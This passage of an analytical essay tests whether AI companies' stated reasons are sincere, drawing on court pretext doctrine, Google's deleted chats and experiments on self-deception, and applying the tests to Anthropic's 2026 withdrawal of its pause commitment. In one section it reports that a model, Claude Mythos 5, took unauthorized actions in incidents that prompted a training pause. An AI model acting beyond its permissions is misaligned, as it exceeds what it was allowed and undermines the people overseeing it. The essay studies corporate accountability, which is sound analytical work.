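| Actions under review | The designation, a ban across all federal agencies, and an order that military contractors stop dealing with Anthropic | The exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |
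| Why the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | A serious violation | Harmless, since Anthropic later made its case to the Pentagon and lost |

A company can be a supply-chain risk under one law and not the other because the statutes define the risk differently. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 law also required deliberate subversion and did not cover a supplier that openly enforces limits the government dislikes.

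Both courts read Michael's memo, so the statutes do not explain why they disagreed about the government's motive. The strongest fact supporting the appeals court is in Lin's own order. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the designation on February 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and said he would impose it if the company did not accept the terms. Under the reasoning in *Breeden*, carrying out an existing threat is little evidence of retaliation for something that happened after the threat was made. Lin answered that the dispute had already been in the news for weeks, and that nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the press began covering it.

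The courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's change of argument. The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic could sabotage an operation in progress, then that it could tamper with updates, and Lin saw this shift as a sign of pretext. The D.C. Circuit considered the risk from updates enough by itself, because Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training. Michael had mentioned that risk in his original memo, so he did not invent it for the lawsuit. But he had treated it as secondary, and the government made it the main argument only when its original one failed.

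The evidence of punishment is strongest for the broadest measures. A military that wants no restrictions has an ordinary reason to stop using a supplier that insists on them, but not to forbid its contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for that order. The narrower exclusion is harder to judge, and the two courts reasonably disagreed about it.

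Neither ruling settles whether Anthropic was sincere about its limits. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but its decision did not depend on them. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

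### What outsiders cannot borrow

Lin could compare the Pentagon's public position with Michael's emails because the lawsuit had brought the emails before her. In lawsuits, each side can usually demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. A critic of an AI company has only what the company publishes, what leaks, and what other people's lawsuits reveal. A missing document is therefore much weaker evidence for an outsider than for a judge who has ordered the company to produce it.

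Burdens of proof don't carry over to outsiders judging an AI company either. Under *McDonnell Douglas*, an employer loses if the court accepts the facts from the first step and the employer gives no reason at the second, but a company can ignore a blogger's questions without any such penalty. Courts also use burdens to reach a decision when the evidence is evenly balanced, whereas an outsider can leave the question open and often should.

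Courts also look for particular forbidden motives, and wanting to make money is rarely one of them. An employer that says it dismissed an older worker for poor performance, when it really wanted to save on salaries, may have lied without breaking the law on age discrimination, so the worker can lose the case. Someone deciding whether to trust an AI company's explanations needs to know whether the company lied, even if its real motive was legal.

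Under the honest-belief rule, an employer's stated reason is not a pretext if the employer sincerely believed it, even if it was mistaken. In *Kariotis v. Navistar* (1997), a company suspected that Katherine Kariotis was exaggerating her limitations after knee surgery to collect disability pay. Investigators it hired filmed her walking, driving and shopping, and the company dismissed her for fraud without asking her doctor. The appeals court acknowledged that the company might have been careless and wrong, but Kariotis lost because she could not show that it disbelieved its own accusation.

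This rule makes sense in employment law, where judges don't want to second-guess every bad decision by a manager. But because the test is designed to expose liars, it also protects people who have talked themselves into believing their stated reason.

Some courts have narrowed the gap. In *Smith v. Chrysler* (1998), another appeals court required the employer to show that it had relied on particular facts and made a reasonably informed decision. *Thomas v. Eastman Kodak* (1999) held that the ban on racial discrimination covers unconscious bias as well as deliberate prejudice. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a personnel manager had dismissed an army reservist on the word of supervisors hostile to his military service. The Supreme Court held that the hospital could be liable even if the manager had no such hostility. A chief executive who sincerely relies on a report from the sales department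 is in much the same position as that manager, so an outsider should ask who supplied the evidence as well as who made the decision.

Even under the stricter rule in *Smith*, a court would probably clear Larch's policy team in the version of the story where they reason from desire. The team read the war reports, consulted four experts and recorded their reasons, so the court would find a considered decision based on particular facts. It would be unlikely to ask why the team found the fourth expert so much more thoughtful than the other three.

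## How a company can pass these tests without being sincere

The signs of pretext that American courts look for have been public for decades, and employment lawyers teach managers to avoid them. Similarly, an AI company that knows what outsiders check can time its essays, choose its sacrifices and word its conditions to pass the tests, whatever its leaders believe.

### Why a known test measures less

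*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if they had no one to impress, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can make their actions look better. When the stakes are low, observers see mostly natural behavior. As the stakes rise, people with more gaming ability improve their appearance more than others do, so observers learn more about who is good at gaming and less about who is naturally good.

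Suppose an AI company, Larch, would score 6 out of 10 for carefulness without gaming the test, and a rival, Alder, would score 4. Alder is good at gaming the test, while Larch is bad at it. If only a few researchers read the scores, Alder adds one point and Larch still leads 6 to 5. If a large government contract depends on the scores, Alder adds four points and wins 8 to 6.

Frankel and Kartik also find that when more people observe the same actions, those actions can become less informative to the people who were already watching. A company's safety policy may have been a fair guide to its intentions when only specialists read it. Now that investors and regulators read it too, the company has more reason to write it for them.

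The remedy that Frankel and Kartik (2020) propose in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* is to commit in advance to trusting the measure less than it seems to deserve. In their model, gaming grows with the weight that the judge puts on the measure. In the simplest case, people vary as much in gaming ability as in quality, and the two are unrelated. With a suitable choice of units, the judge's average squared error is then

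error = (1 − weight)² + weight⁴

A judge has an error of 1 whether they ignore the measure (weight 0) or take it at face value (weight 1). The best weight, about 0.59, cuts the error to 0.29. People game the measure less at that weight, so the judge will be tempted to trust it more and has to resist. An outsider could apply this by deciding beforehand to give no well-known test a likelihood ratio above, say, 3, however good the company's result looks.

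Higher stakes don't always make a measure worse. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) compared similar Brazilian students who took the same exam, either as part of an assessment of their schools or for admission to a top university. The gap between rich and poor students was wider on the entrance exam, probably because rich students prepared for it, but the scores also predicted college results better. Companies that prepare for these tests by publishing dated predictions or inviting outside judges would likewise give outsiders more evidence to judge them by.

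### Six ways to prepare

The easiest trick is to publish the new view before the deal. Larch could publish its essay on democracies in March and open formal talks with the ministry in September. But Larch would probably have begun preparing for the work before March, and the ministry has visitor logs and procurement files that Larch can't edit. An outsider should search both sides' records for the earliest sign of the deal.

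Larch could also make a small sacrifice, such as turning down a $2 million contract that its engineers never wanted, and spend more than that advertising the refusal. Publicity out of proportion to the loss is a sign of this. Outsiders can work out the loss as a share of revenue before reading the company's account of it. They should also look for sacrifices the company didn't advertise, because those did nothing for its reputation.

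Executives can also avoid making predictions that can be scored by saying only what "could" happen. This evasion is easiest to see when the same executives give investors dated revenue targets but never attach a date or a number to a danger. Outsiders can ask for a date or a number and publish any refusal. They can also report how many of the company's claims could be scored. If Larch made 20 claims and only three had deadlines, a perfect score on those three means little.

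A company can tell every audience the same thing just by having employees repeat a paragraph that its lawyers have approved. People who share a belief usually express it in their own words, so the same sentence in a Senate hearing, a recruiting talk and a prospectus suggests a script. The company's budget and its answers to unexpected questions are harder to fake.

A company can publish a changelog that hides one important deletion among thirty repaired links, or that gives an edit's purpose ("clearer") without mentioning what the new text allows. The notice that SB 53 requires doesn't prevent either trick. Outsiders should rank the changes by importance before they open the changelog, so that the company's description doesn't influence the ranking.

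A company can set elastic conditions, worded broadly enough to fit whatever happens. Suppose Larch promises to keep its ban on military sales unless "the security environment deteriorates significantly". An outsider can test this wording against past years. If Larch could plausibly have declared the condition met in nine of the last ten, the promise places almost no restraint on it. Larch should then have to name a year in which the condition was not met, and explain why, before its next decision.

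Preparing for one test can make another harder to pass. Larch publishes its essay early to improve the order of dates, but doing so also commits it to predictions that outsiders can score.

### Google's disappearing chats

A company can weaken the test of private records by making sure that few revealing records survive. Judges in three antitrust cases criticized Google for doing this.

From 2008, Google set many employee chats to disappear after 24 hours unless someone turned history on. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, but Google left each employee to decide which chats to save. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and Google kept deleting the unsaved chats until February 2023, according to the filings that Edelman summarizes in *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Search)*. Edelman is a longtime critic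 of Google, but his summary is mostly quotations from the judge and the parties.

The government's lawyers quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking in a chat, "can we change the setting of this group to history off". They also said Google had warned staff since at least 2003 to be careful what they put in writing, and quoted a message that read, "Let's not talk about markets and market share via email." Google trained employees to copy its lawyers on anything they wrote about two kinds of contract at issue in the case. It then withheld tens of thousands of records as confidential legal communications, and later admitted they were not. Pichai testified that he had sometimes marked emails as privileged just to show they were confidential.

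The judges differed on how far to go. MLex's *Google sanctioned in US Play Store antitrust litigation* (2023) quotes James Donato, who heard the cases about Google's app store, as concluding that Google "intended to subvert the discovery process". According to Courthouse News, he accepted that Google could normally delete chats whenever it liked, but found that it fell "strikingly short" of its duties once the lawsuits began. He let the jury infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google. In a 2024 order in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC*, he called the trial evidence about false claims of legal privilege even more troubling.

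Amit Mehta, the judge in the Google search case, wrote that the company had trained its employees, "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". But he made no finding about intent, and he declined to punish Google because the penalties the government wanted would not have changed his view of its liability. The Star's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence* (2024) treats his remarks as a warning to other companies. Leonie Brinkema, the judge in the advertising technology case, wrote that Google's disregard of the rules on evidence "may well be sanctionable", as Edelman notes in *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*.

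Google answered that it had taken reasonable steps and had not meant to deprive anyone of evidence, and that its opponents had waited too long to object. It argued that the rule on lost electronic records "does not call for perfection", according to Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*. It also said the plaintiffs had a huge collection of emails, contracts and presentations and had not shown that the chats contained anything different, which nobody can check now that the chats are gone.

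Mehta thought it "no wonder" that the case lacked the openly anticompetitive messages seen in the case against Microsoft. Outsiders should be equally unsurprised when a search of a company's records finds nothing. Suppose, as before, that one email in 10,000 contains a confession at a company using a pretext, compared with one in a million at a sincere company. Finding none in 5,000 emails gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 in favor of sincerity. If the company has deleted all but 500 of those emails, the ratio falls to about 1.05.

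A company that often faces lawsuits has an ordinary reason to fear careless phrases, so Google's deletions don't show that it lied about AI. But many of its chats from 2018, when it made its weapons pledge, would have disappeared within a day. If no candid message about the pledge ever comes to light, that will be little evidence about Google's motives. An outsider should find out which messages a company keeps before crediting it with a clean record.

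### Choosing to see the commission first

In *Bribing the Self*, the experimenters decided when advisors learned about their commission. In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023) let the advisors choose. Across their experiments, 9,323 participants advised clients on two products, one of uncertain quality. Each advisor got a clue about the uncertain product and learned which recommendation would earn 15 cents. In the main experiment, advisors could ask to see either the commission or the clue first.

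Many advisors paid to choose whether they saw the commission or the clue about quality first. When seeing the commission first cost 5 cents, a third of the commission itself, 41% paid. In a separate group that had to pay to see the clue about quality first, 30% did. Evidently some advisors wanted to limit their own bias, while others wanted to leave room for it. Among professionals who chose to see quality first, 53% said they wanted to limit bias, compared with 7% of those who chose to see the commission first.

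The researchers gave advisors their preferred order only 75% of the time, to separate the effect of the order from the character of the people who chose it. Among advisors who got the order they preferred and whose clue conflicted with their commission, those who had asked to see the commission first recommended the product that paid it 19 to 20 percentage points more often. There was no gap among advisors who didn't get their preferred order, so character alone can't explain the difference.

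How a company makes a decision is therefore evidence of whether the decision can be trusted. If Larch's policy team had to write down its judgment of the war reports before learning what the defense contract was worth, that would be a reason to trust its conclusion. There would be reason to doubt it if the sales department commissioned the review and put the revenue forecast on the first page, even if everyone on the team was honest.

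Managers may know that the order in which advisors see information affects their advice, and may exploit this. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia asked other participants to choose what an advisor would see first. Of those who would earn money if the advisor recommended the product that paid her a commission, 58% showed her the commission first, compared with 44% of those who would earn money if the client got the better product. The difference is modest and the sums were tiny. However, raising the stakes tenfold or a hundredfold did not significantly change how much the order affected advice. A company could also stage a blind review by choosing reviewers whose answer it already knows, so outsiders should ask who picked the reviewers.

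### When nobody is faking

Some companies will pass tests of sincerity without trying, because their leaders have deceived themselves. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves to persuade others better, since a sincere speaker has no lie to conceal.

*Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) tested this idea with 288 people who took an intelligence test in groups of four. The researchers told half of them that they could earn €15 by convincing interviewers that they had scored in the top two. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, and earned more for being accurate. An accurate group would average 50%. Those who expected to persuade interviewers averaged 62.0%, and the others 57.8%. This difference was barely significant and depended on one unusual participant, but a second experiment with 400 people found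 a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%.

The extra confidence made participants more persuasive. Before the interviews, the researchers gave participants feedback that was wrong a quarter of the time, which raised or lowered their confidence partly by chance. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the interviewers' estimates by about a third of a point, even though the interviewers earned money for judging correctly. In a similar experiment, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that people who expected to persuade others also searched for information in ways that got them more flattering feedback.

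AI executives spend much of their time persuading investors, recruits and legislators, which gives them a motive to believe their own case before they make it. They might then make real sacrifices for that belief. Nobody knows how large this effect is among them.

The table ranks the tests from the most to the least expensive to fake. The order is a judgment, and it would change with circumstances because a loss that would ruin a small company may be trivial for a large one.

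| Test | What it costs to fake | Would a self-deceived company pass without trying? |
|---|---|---|
| Large act against interest | Whatever the company gives up | Often, if the sacrifice serves the belief |
| Principle applied when it hurts | A loss on each unwelcome occasion | Usually not |
| Specific condition with an outside judge | Keeping the promise when it becomes inconvenient | Only if the judge agrees that the condition was met |
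| Predictions with deadlines | Giving up bold claims that would help its case | Usually not, since its errors lean in the convenient direction |
| Review completed before the incentive is known | The risk of an unwelcome answer on record | No, because it would have to set up the review |
| Private records | Years of discipline among staff, and legal risk | Yes |
| View before incentive | Foresight and a few months' delay | Usually not, unless it foresaw the incentive |
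| Same account to every audience | Some of its lawyers' time | Yes |
| Announced change | Almost nothing | Yes |

Tests that require a large sacrifice are not always the best at finding self-deception. A sincere but biased company might give up a large contract for its belief and still fail to notice that all its forecasting errors had favored its business. The tests that are easiest to pass are useful mainly when a company fails them. Almost any company can announce a change or give every audience the same account, so one that does neither has probably been careless or has something to hide.

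## All the tests applied to one case: Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic withdrew the best-known promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), to stop developing or releasing more dangerous models if its safeguards fell behind. The company and the person who led the change both explained it at length, and outsiders can now compare those explanations with what happened over the next nine months.

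### What Anthropic promised and what it changed

Anthropic's first RSP, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place before going further. The policy grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), defining ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and leaving ASL-4 and above mostly undefined until Anthropic knew more. If the next level's safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to wait. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

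In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), that promise is gone. The company kept the safeguards it already had and added three things:

- **Industry-wide recommendations.** These describe what every leading developer should do at each level of danger, such as protecting model weights from theft by governments. Anthropic promotes them but does not promise to follow them alone.
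- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap.** This is a public list of goals. Anthropic grades its own progress and says the goals are not hard commitments.
- **Risk Reports.** Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes an assessment of how dangerous its models are, including some that only its staff use, and explains why it went ahead with them.

### The reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. The first was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The other reasons were an "anti-regulatory political climate" and the difficulty of the higher safeguards, some of which no company could achieve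 alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

The announcement also reviewed what the company had hoped for in 2023.

| Hope in 2023 | Anthropic's assessment in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| The policy would force Anthropic to build safeguards | It worked: the company developed better filters for weapons questions and put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025 |
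| Other companies would adopt similar policies, and laws might follow | It worked: OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months, and California, New York and the European Union drew on the idea |
| Reaching a threshold would create agreement about the danger | It mostly failed, because nobody could say for certain when a model had reached one |
| Governments would help with the hardest safeguards by the time companies needed them | It had not happened, and federal action was slow |

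In the policy itself, Anthropic put more weight on a collective action problem. It reasoned that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and began pushing for the change a month later. He says his main complaint was that the old policy distorted the company's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, perhaps for years, so he felt the company was under enormous pressure to conclude that its models had not. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted it to be able to report a danger without such a heavy penalty.

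### What GovAI and the critics made of it

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund analyzed the change for GovAI, a research institute for AI governance. Their first reaction was rather negative, because they thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive as they compared the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have put it behind its rivals. It could have kept the promise and then used its escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred the third option, which was to drop the promise and explain why. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new reports, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

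The strongest critics object more to the broken promise than to the new policy. Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with admitting the change before it had to, but argues that people had relied on the promise, some when deciding where to work. He concludes that outsiders should treat the company's new commitments as statements of intent. Other critics dispute the claim that the thresholds failed to create agreement. They say models had only just become dangerous enough to alarm anyone, and that Anthropic gave up when it should have been warning people.

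Breaking a promise can do harm even when the reasons are sincere. The tests deal only with the reasons.

### Timing

The evidence Anthropic cited had accumulated over almost two years. RAND published its report in May 2024. The political climate changed in January 2025, when President Trump took office. Anthropic's clearest experience of an ambiguous threshold came in May 2025, when it adopted ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that one of its models didn't need them.

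Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, three months before the company adopted ASL-3, so he can't have got the idea from that experience, though it may have persuaded his colleagues. He has also said that the poor prospects for regulation were already known by 2026.

Anthropic always had an incentive to drop the commitment, because a pause would have been expensive, but the incentive grew shortly before the change. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that Anthropic had hired lawyers to prepare for a stock market listing. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy updates that "confidently ruling out" a threshold for automating AI research "is becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would have required only a written case that the risks were under control, but the next research threshold was much more demanding. Anthropic announced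 $30 billion in new funding on February 12, published version 3.0 on February 24, and filed confidentially for its listing about three months later.

On the day the new policy came out, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic an ultimatum over the Pentagon's contract terms. The timing was probably a coincidence, because Anthropic had set at least one of the Roadmap's goals by February 19, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

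Karnofsky's early start suggests that he, at least, wasn't reacting to the listing. But the company took a year to agree with him, and did so when the old promise was closer to constraining it. Rewriting a policy takes time, so the timing is only weak evidence of motivated reasoning, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.5, and it doesn't help identify a pretext.

### What different audiences heard

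Anthropic does badly on the test of whether it described the old promise consistently. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that he had only ever said that the policy made clear where the lines were, and that the company might still move them. Remembered conversations are weak evidence, but Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. GovAI found that the company had failed to correct that impression. The written policy, however, had an escape clause in a footnote, and Anthropic could revise the whole document.

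That failure concerns how the company described its promise in earlier years. Its reasons for dropping the promise were more consistent, though not identical. The company wrote that a collective action problem had driven the change. Karnofsky wrote that he doesn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, because some rivals would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. Both accounts imply that pausing alone would achieve little, but they differ on whether an agreement could solve the problem. Karnofsky was writing for himself, and a company with a rehearsed cover story would probably have made its accounts match more closely, so the result is neutral.

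### Direction of interest

The change clearly suited Anthropic, since a long pause could have cost it much of its rapid revenue growth in 2026. The new reports and goals take staff time and may embarrass the company, but these burdens are small by comparison. A company led by its wishes would be more likely to make such a change than one led by evidence, and a ratio of 2 in favor of motivated reasoning seems fair.

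Anthropic later paused some training, though it no longer had to. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work.

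In November, Anthropic disclosed the six-week delay to its next model. Dario Amodei said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

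These decisions count in Anthropic's favor. A company that dropped its promise because it never meant to stop would probably not have stopped within six months. Mowshowitz had said in advance that he would publicly admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it paused for an extended period at significant cost. Several weeks may be too short to qualify. The summer's incidents had also given Anthropic a strong reason to look careful.

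### Predictions

The table scores what Anthropic said or implied in February on the same scale as OpenAI's and Meta's statements. Anthropic's "moderate confidence" in one Roadmap goal counts as 60%.

| Claim in February 2026 | Probability | Outcome by early December | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will publish Risk Reports every three to six months | 95% | True so far | 0.0025 |
| By January 1, 2027, its own testers will find at least as many ways past its weapons filters as the outsiders it pays to look | 60% | True: it completed the goal on October 6 | 0.16 |
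| Binding federal action on AI safety will be slow | 80% | True: Amodei was still outlining possible legislation in November | 0.04 |
| Washington will not take up AI safety just because AI becomes more capable | 80% | Mostly false | 0.64 |

The average score is 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But Anthropic controlled the first two outcomes, and the two political forecasts average 0.34, which is worse than always saying 50%.

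The forecast about Washington soon proved wrong. In June President Trump ordered agencies to develop classified tests for identifying the most capable models. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) describes how developers could then voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other partners. By November, as Amodei notes, the White House had also backed steps like Anthropic's embedded evaluators and set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Anthropic had therefore declared one of its 2023 hopes a failure a few months before that hope began to come true. Few people foresaw the summer's incidents, so the error doesn't show that Anthropic was insincere in February, but it did make dropping the promise look more reasonable.

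Karnofsky's bolder forecast was that no leading company would pause for long because of a policy like the RSP. OpenAI placed special restrictions on its Astra model in August under its own framework, but its two-week training pause came after a break-in. The forecast has held so far, though narrowly.

Anthropic has done most of what it said it would do. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) came about six months after the first one, close to the longest gap the policy allows. The report includes a section on unreleased models and Claude's review of the company's reasoning about misalignment, though Claude is not really independent of the company. Mowshowitz notes that METR has questioned the report's methods. By April 2 Anthropic had met two easy Roadmap goals by launching ambitious security projects and writing an internal report on how changing the way it keeps data could improve its safeguards.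 The testing goal was harder, and Anthropic checked it by comparing an automated system's results with what outsiders had found between April and September.

This follow-through is about 1.5 times as likely if the change of view was sincere as if it was a pretext. It does little to show whether the reasoning was motivated, because a company that had persuaded itself that the change was right would also keep its new promises.

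### Consistency with its advocacy

If no company can safely pause alone, the natural remedy is a rule that applies to all of them. GovAI made this point in March, writing that Anthropic, by its own logic, should push harder for regulation and that its efforts seemed to lag behind.

The company has since done more. In June it said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and in the autumn Amodei called for laws to control its pace. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes another Roadmap goal, a policy proposal on how fast AI research should go. But the draft bill that leaked in October would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz did not think it clearly better than no bill.

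Amodei's November essay raises another difficulty. He wrote that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first and because AI has great benefits. If a pause would be undesirable even if others joined, the collective action problem can't be the whole reason for dropping the promise. His position is still coherent, since he supports a slowdown required by law and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. But the February explanation gave readers the impression that rivals were the main obstacle.

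The record is slightly less consistent than one would expect from a sincere believer in the argument. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 against Anthropic is reasonable for both pretext and motivated reasoning.

### Openness

Anthropic published the new policy, its reasons and an admission that some of its hopes had failed, all on the same day. It also kept the old versions online. This was much more open than OpenAI's deletion of its ban on military use.

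Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 of the policy never uses the word "pause", so readers have to infer from phrases such as "more realistic unilateral commitments" that the central promise is gone. Karnofsky was more direct, calling the move away from an implied promise to pause the biggest change in the new version. The policy's introduction is also clearer than the announcement, because it contrasts the old commitment with the new approach. Anthropic has posted marked-up comparisons for smaller revisions, but its list of versions has none for the larger changes in 3.0.

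An announcement that obscures the most important deletion deserves less credit than a fully open one. The ratio is about 1.5 in favor of sincerity over pretext. Between sincerity and motivated reasoning it is 1, which favors neither.

### Conditions stated in advance

Anthropic did not use its escape clause about less careful rivals. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which others went ahead while it paused, "has not yet arisen", so no condition it had announced in advance explains the change. Rewriting the policy also let the company avoid the public admission of risk that the clause would have required.

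Anthropic's old promise to pause might soon have mattered, because on November 10 the company told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which involves doubling the pace of AI progress. It based this claim on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a day earlier Anthropic had reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about the company's overall progress.

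GovAI notes that Anthropic had also used a doubling in the pace of progress to interpret the highest research threshold in its old policy. Crossing that threshold would have called for protection against theft by governments, and Karnofsky doubted that the company could provide this in time without pausing. This means Anthropic dropped its promise about nine months before it reached roughly the point where the promise could have forced it to pause. The decision was less last-minute than its 2025 change to a security standard, but the timing still gives a ratio of 2 in favor of motivated reasoning.

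The same disclosure supports Karnofsky's argument that a company will report dangers more honestly if doing so doesn't trigger a ruinous penalty. Anthropic had made the threshold harder to meet in April and July, so a company unwilling to admit crossing it could have argued that it hadn't.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets new conditions for delay. If the company develops a model that crosses this threshold and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Anthropic decides whether either condition applies, and the first would not apply in a close race.

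The revisions since February have strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April the company allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, to demand outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In July it agreed to disclose every redaction, but it also stopped guaranteeing that all staff with regular clearance could see the full reports. It now guarantees access for at least 200 employees.

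### What insiders have revealed

No private memo has surfaced in which Anthropic's leaders give a different reason for the change. Karnofsky's account is the best evidence available. He had a large financial interest, since he works for the company and is married to Daniela Amodei, its president. But the template he helped METR develop in 2023 already allowed a company to keep going if its rivals were reckless, so he did not invent that argument in 2026. He also admitted that he had expected companies to revise such policies more easily than they did and had overestimated how clearly tests would reveal danger.

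His account favors sincerity over pretext by perhaps 3 to 1. His long-held views also count against motivated reasoning, by 1.5 to 1, although he already had reasons in 2023 to want Anthropic to succeed.

### How to combine the results

If the test results are independent, an outsider can multiply their likelihood ratios. Six tests with a ratio of 2 each would give a combined ratio of 2⁶ = 64, which would raise a probability of 50% to more than 98%.

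The ratios can't be multiplied like this when the results share a cause. Suppose 80% of sincere companies and 40% of insincere ones have a skilled policy staff, and that companies with such a staff pass all six tests while the rest fail all six. Each test alone has a ratio of 80/40 = 2. But a company that passes one test passes them all, so the six together also have a ratio of 2, and the probability rises only to 67%.

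The general rule is to judge each result in light of those already counted:

combined ratio = ratio of A × ratio of B given A × ratio of C given A and B

Nobody knows these conditional ratios for real companies. A practical substitute is to group results that probably share a cause, keep only the strongest result from each group, and multiply the ratios for those.

The table separates whether Anthropic's leaders believed their stated reasons from whether those reasons, if sincere, would have been enough to drop the commitment without the incentive. If both are true, the change was either an update or an openly explained change of strategy. If the leaders believed their reasons but would not have dropped the commitment without the incentive, it was motivated reasoning. If they didn't believe their reasons, the reasons were a pretext. Ratios above 1 favor Anthropic.

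| Test | Did its leaders believe the reasons? | If so, were the reasons enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 1 | 2/3 |
| Audiences | 1 | 1 |
| Direction of interest | 1 | 1/2 |
| Predictions and follow-through | 3/2 | 1 |
| Consistency | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Openness | 3/2 | 1 |
| Conditions stated in advance | 1 | 1/2 |
| Insiders | 3 | 3/2 |
| **All multiplied** | **4.5** | **1/6** |
| **Grouped by cause** | **3** | **1/2** |

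Timing, direction of interest and prior conditions mostly reflect the fact that the old promise was about to become expensive. Multiplying their ratios would count that fact three times, so together they contribute a single ratio of 1/2. The announcement and Karnofsky's account both reflect a decision to explain the change at length, so together they contribute a single ratio of 3. The other results cancel out.

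### The verdict

The conclusion depends on the probability an outsider starts with. In the table, a trusting outsider starts by giving each question an 80% chance of a favorable answer, a neutral one 50%, and a skeptical one 20%. Each cell shows the probability before and after accounting for the grouped evidence.

| Starting view | Pretext | Motivated reasoning | The reasons were sincere and sufficient |
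|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 20% → 8% | 16% → 31% | 64% → 62% |
| Neutral | 50% → 25% | 25% → 50% | 25% → 25% |
| Skeptical | 80% → 57% | 16% → 38% | 4% → 5% |

The probability that Anthropic's reasons were sincere and sufficient therefore ranges from 5% to 62%. Multiplying every ratio as if the tests were independent would lower that range to 2%–38%, mainly because it would count the same incentive three times.

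The evidence hardly changes anyone's overall confidence in Anthropic's explanation, but whatever they believed beforehand, it makes pretext much less likely and motivated reasoning about twice as likely. The neutral outsider should conclude that Anthropic's leaders probably meant what they said, but might well not have been persuaded if the old promise had been easy to keep.

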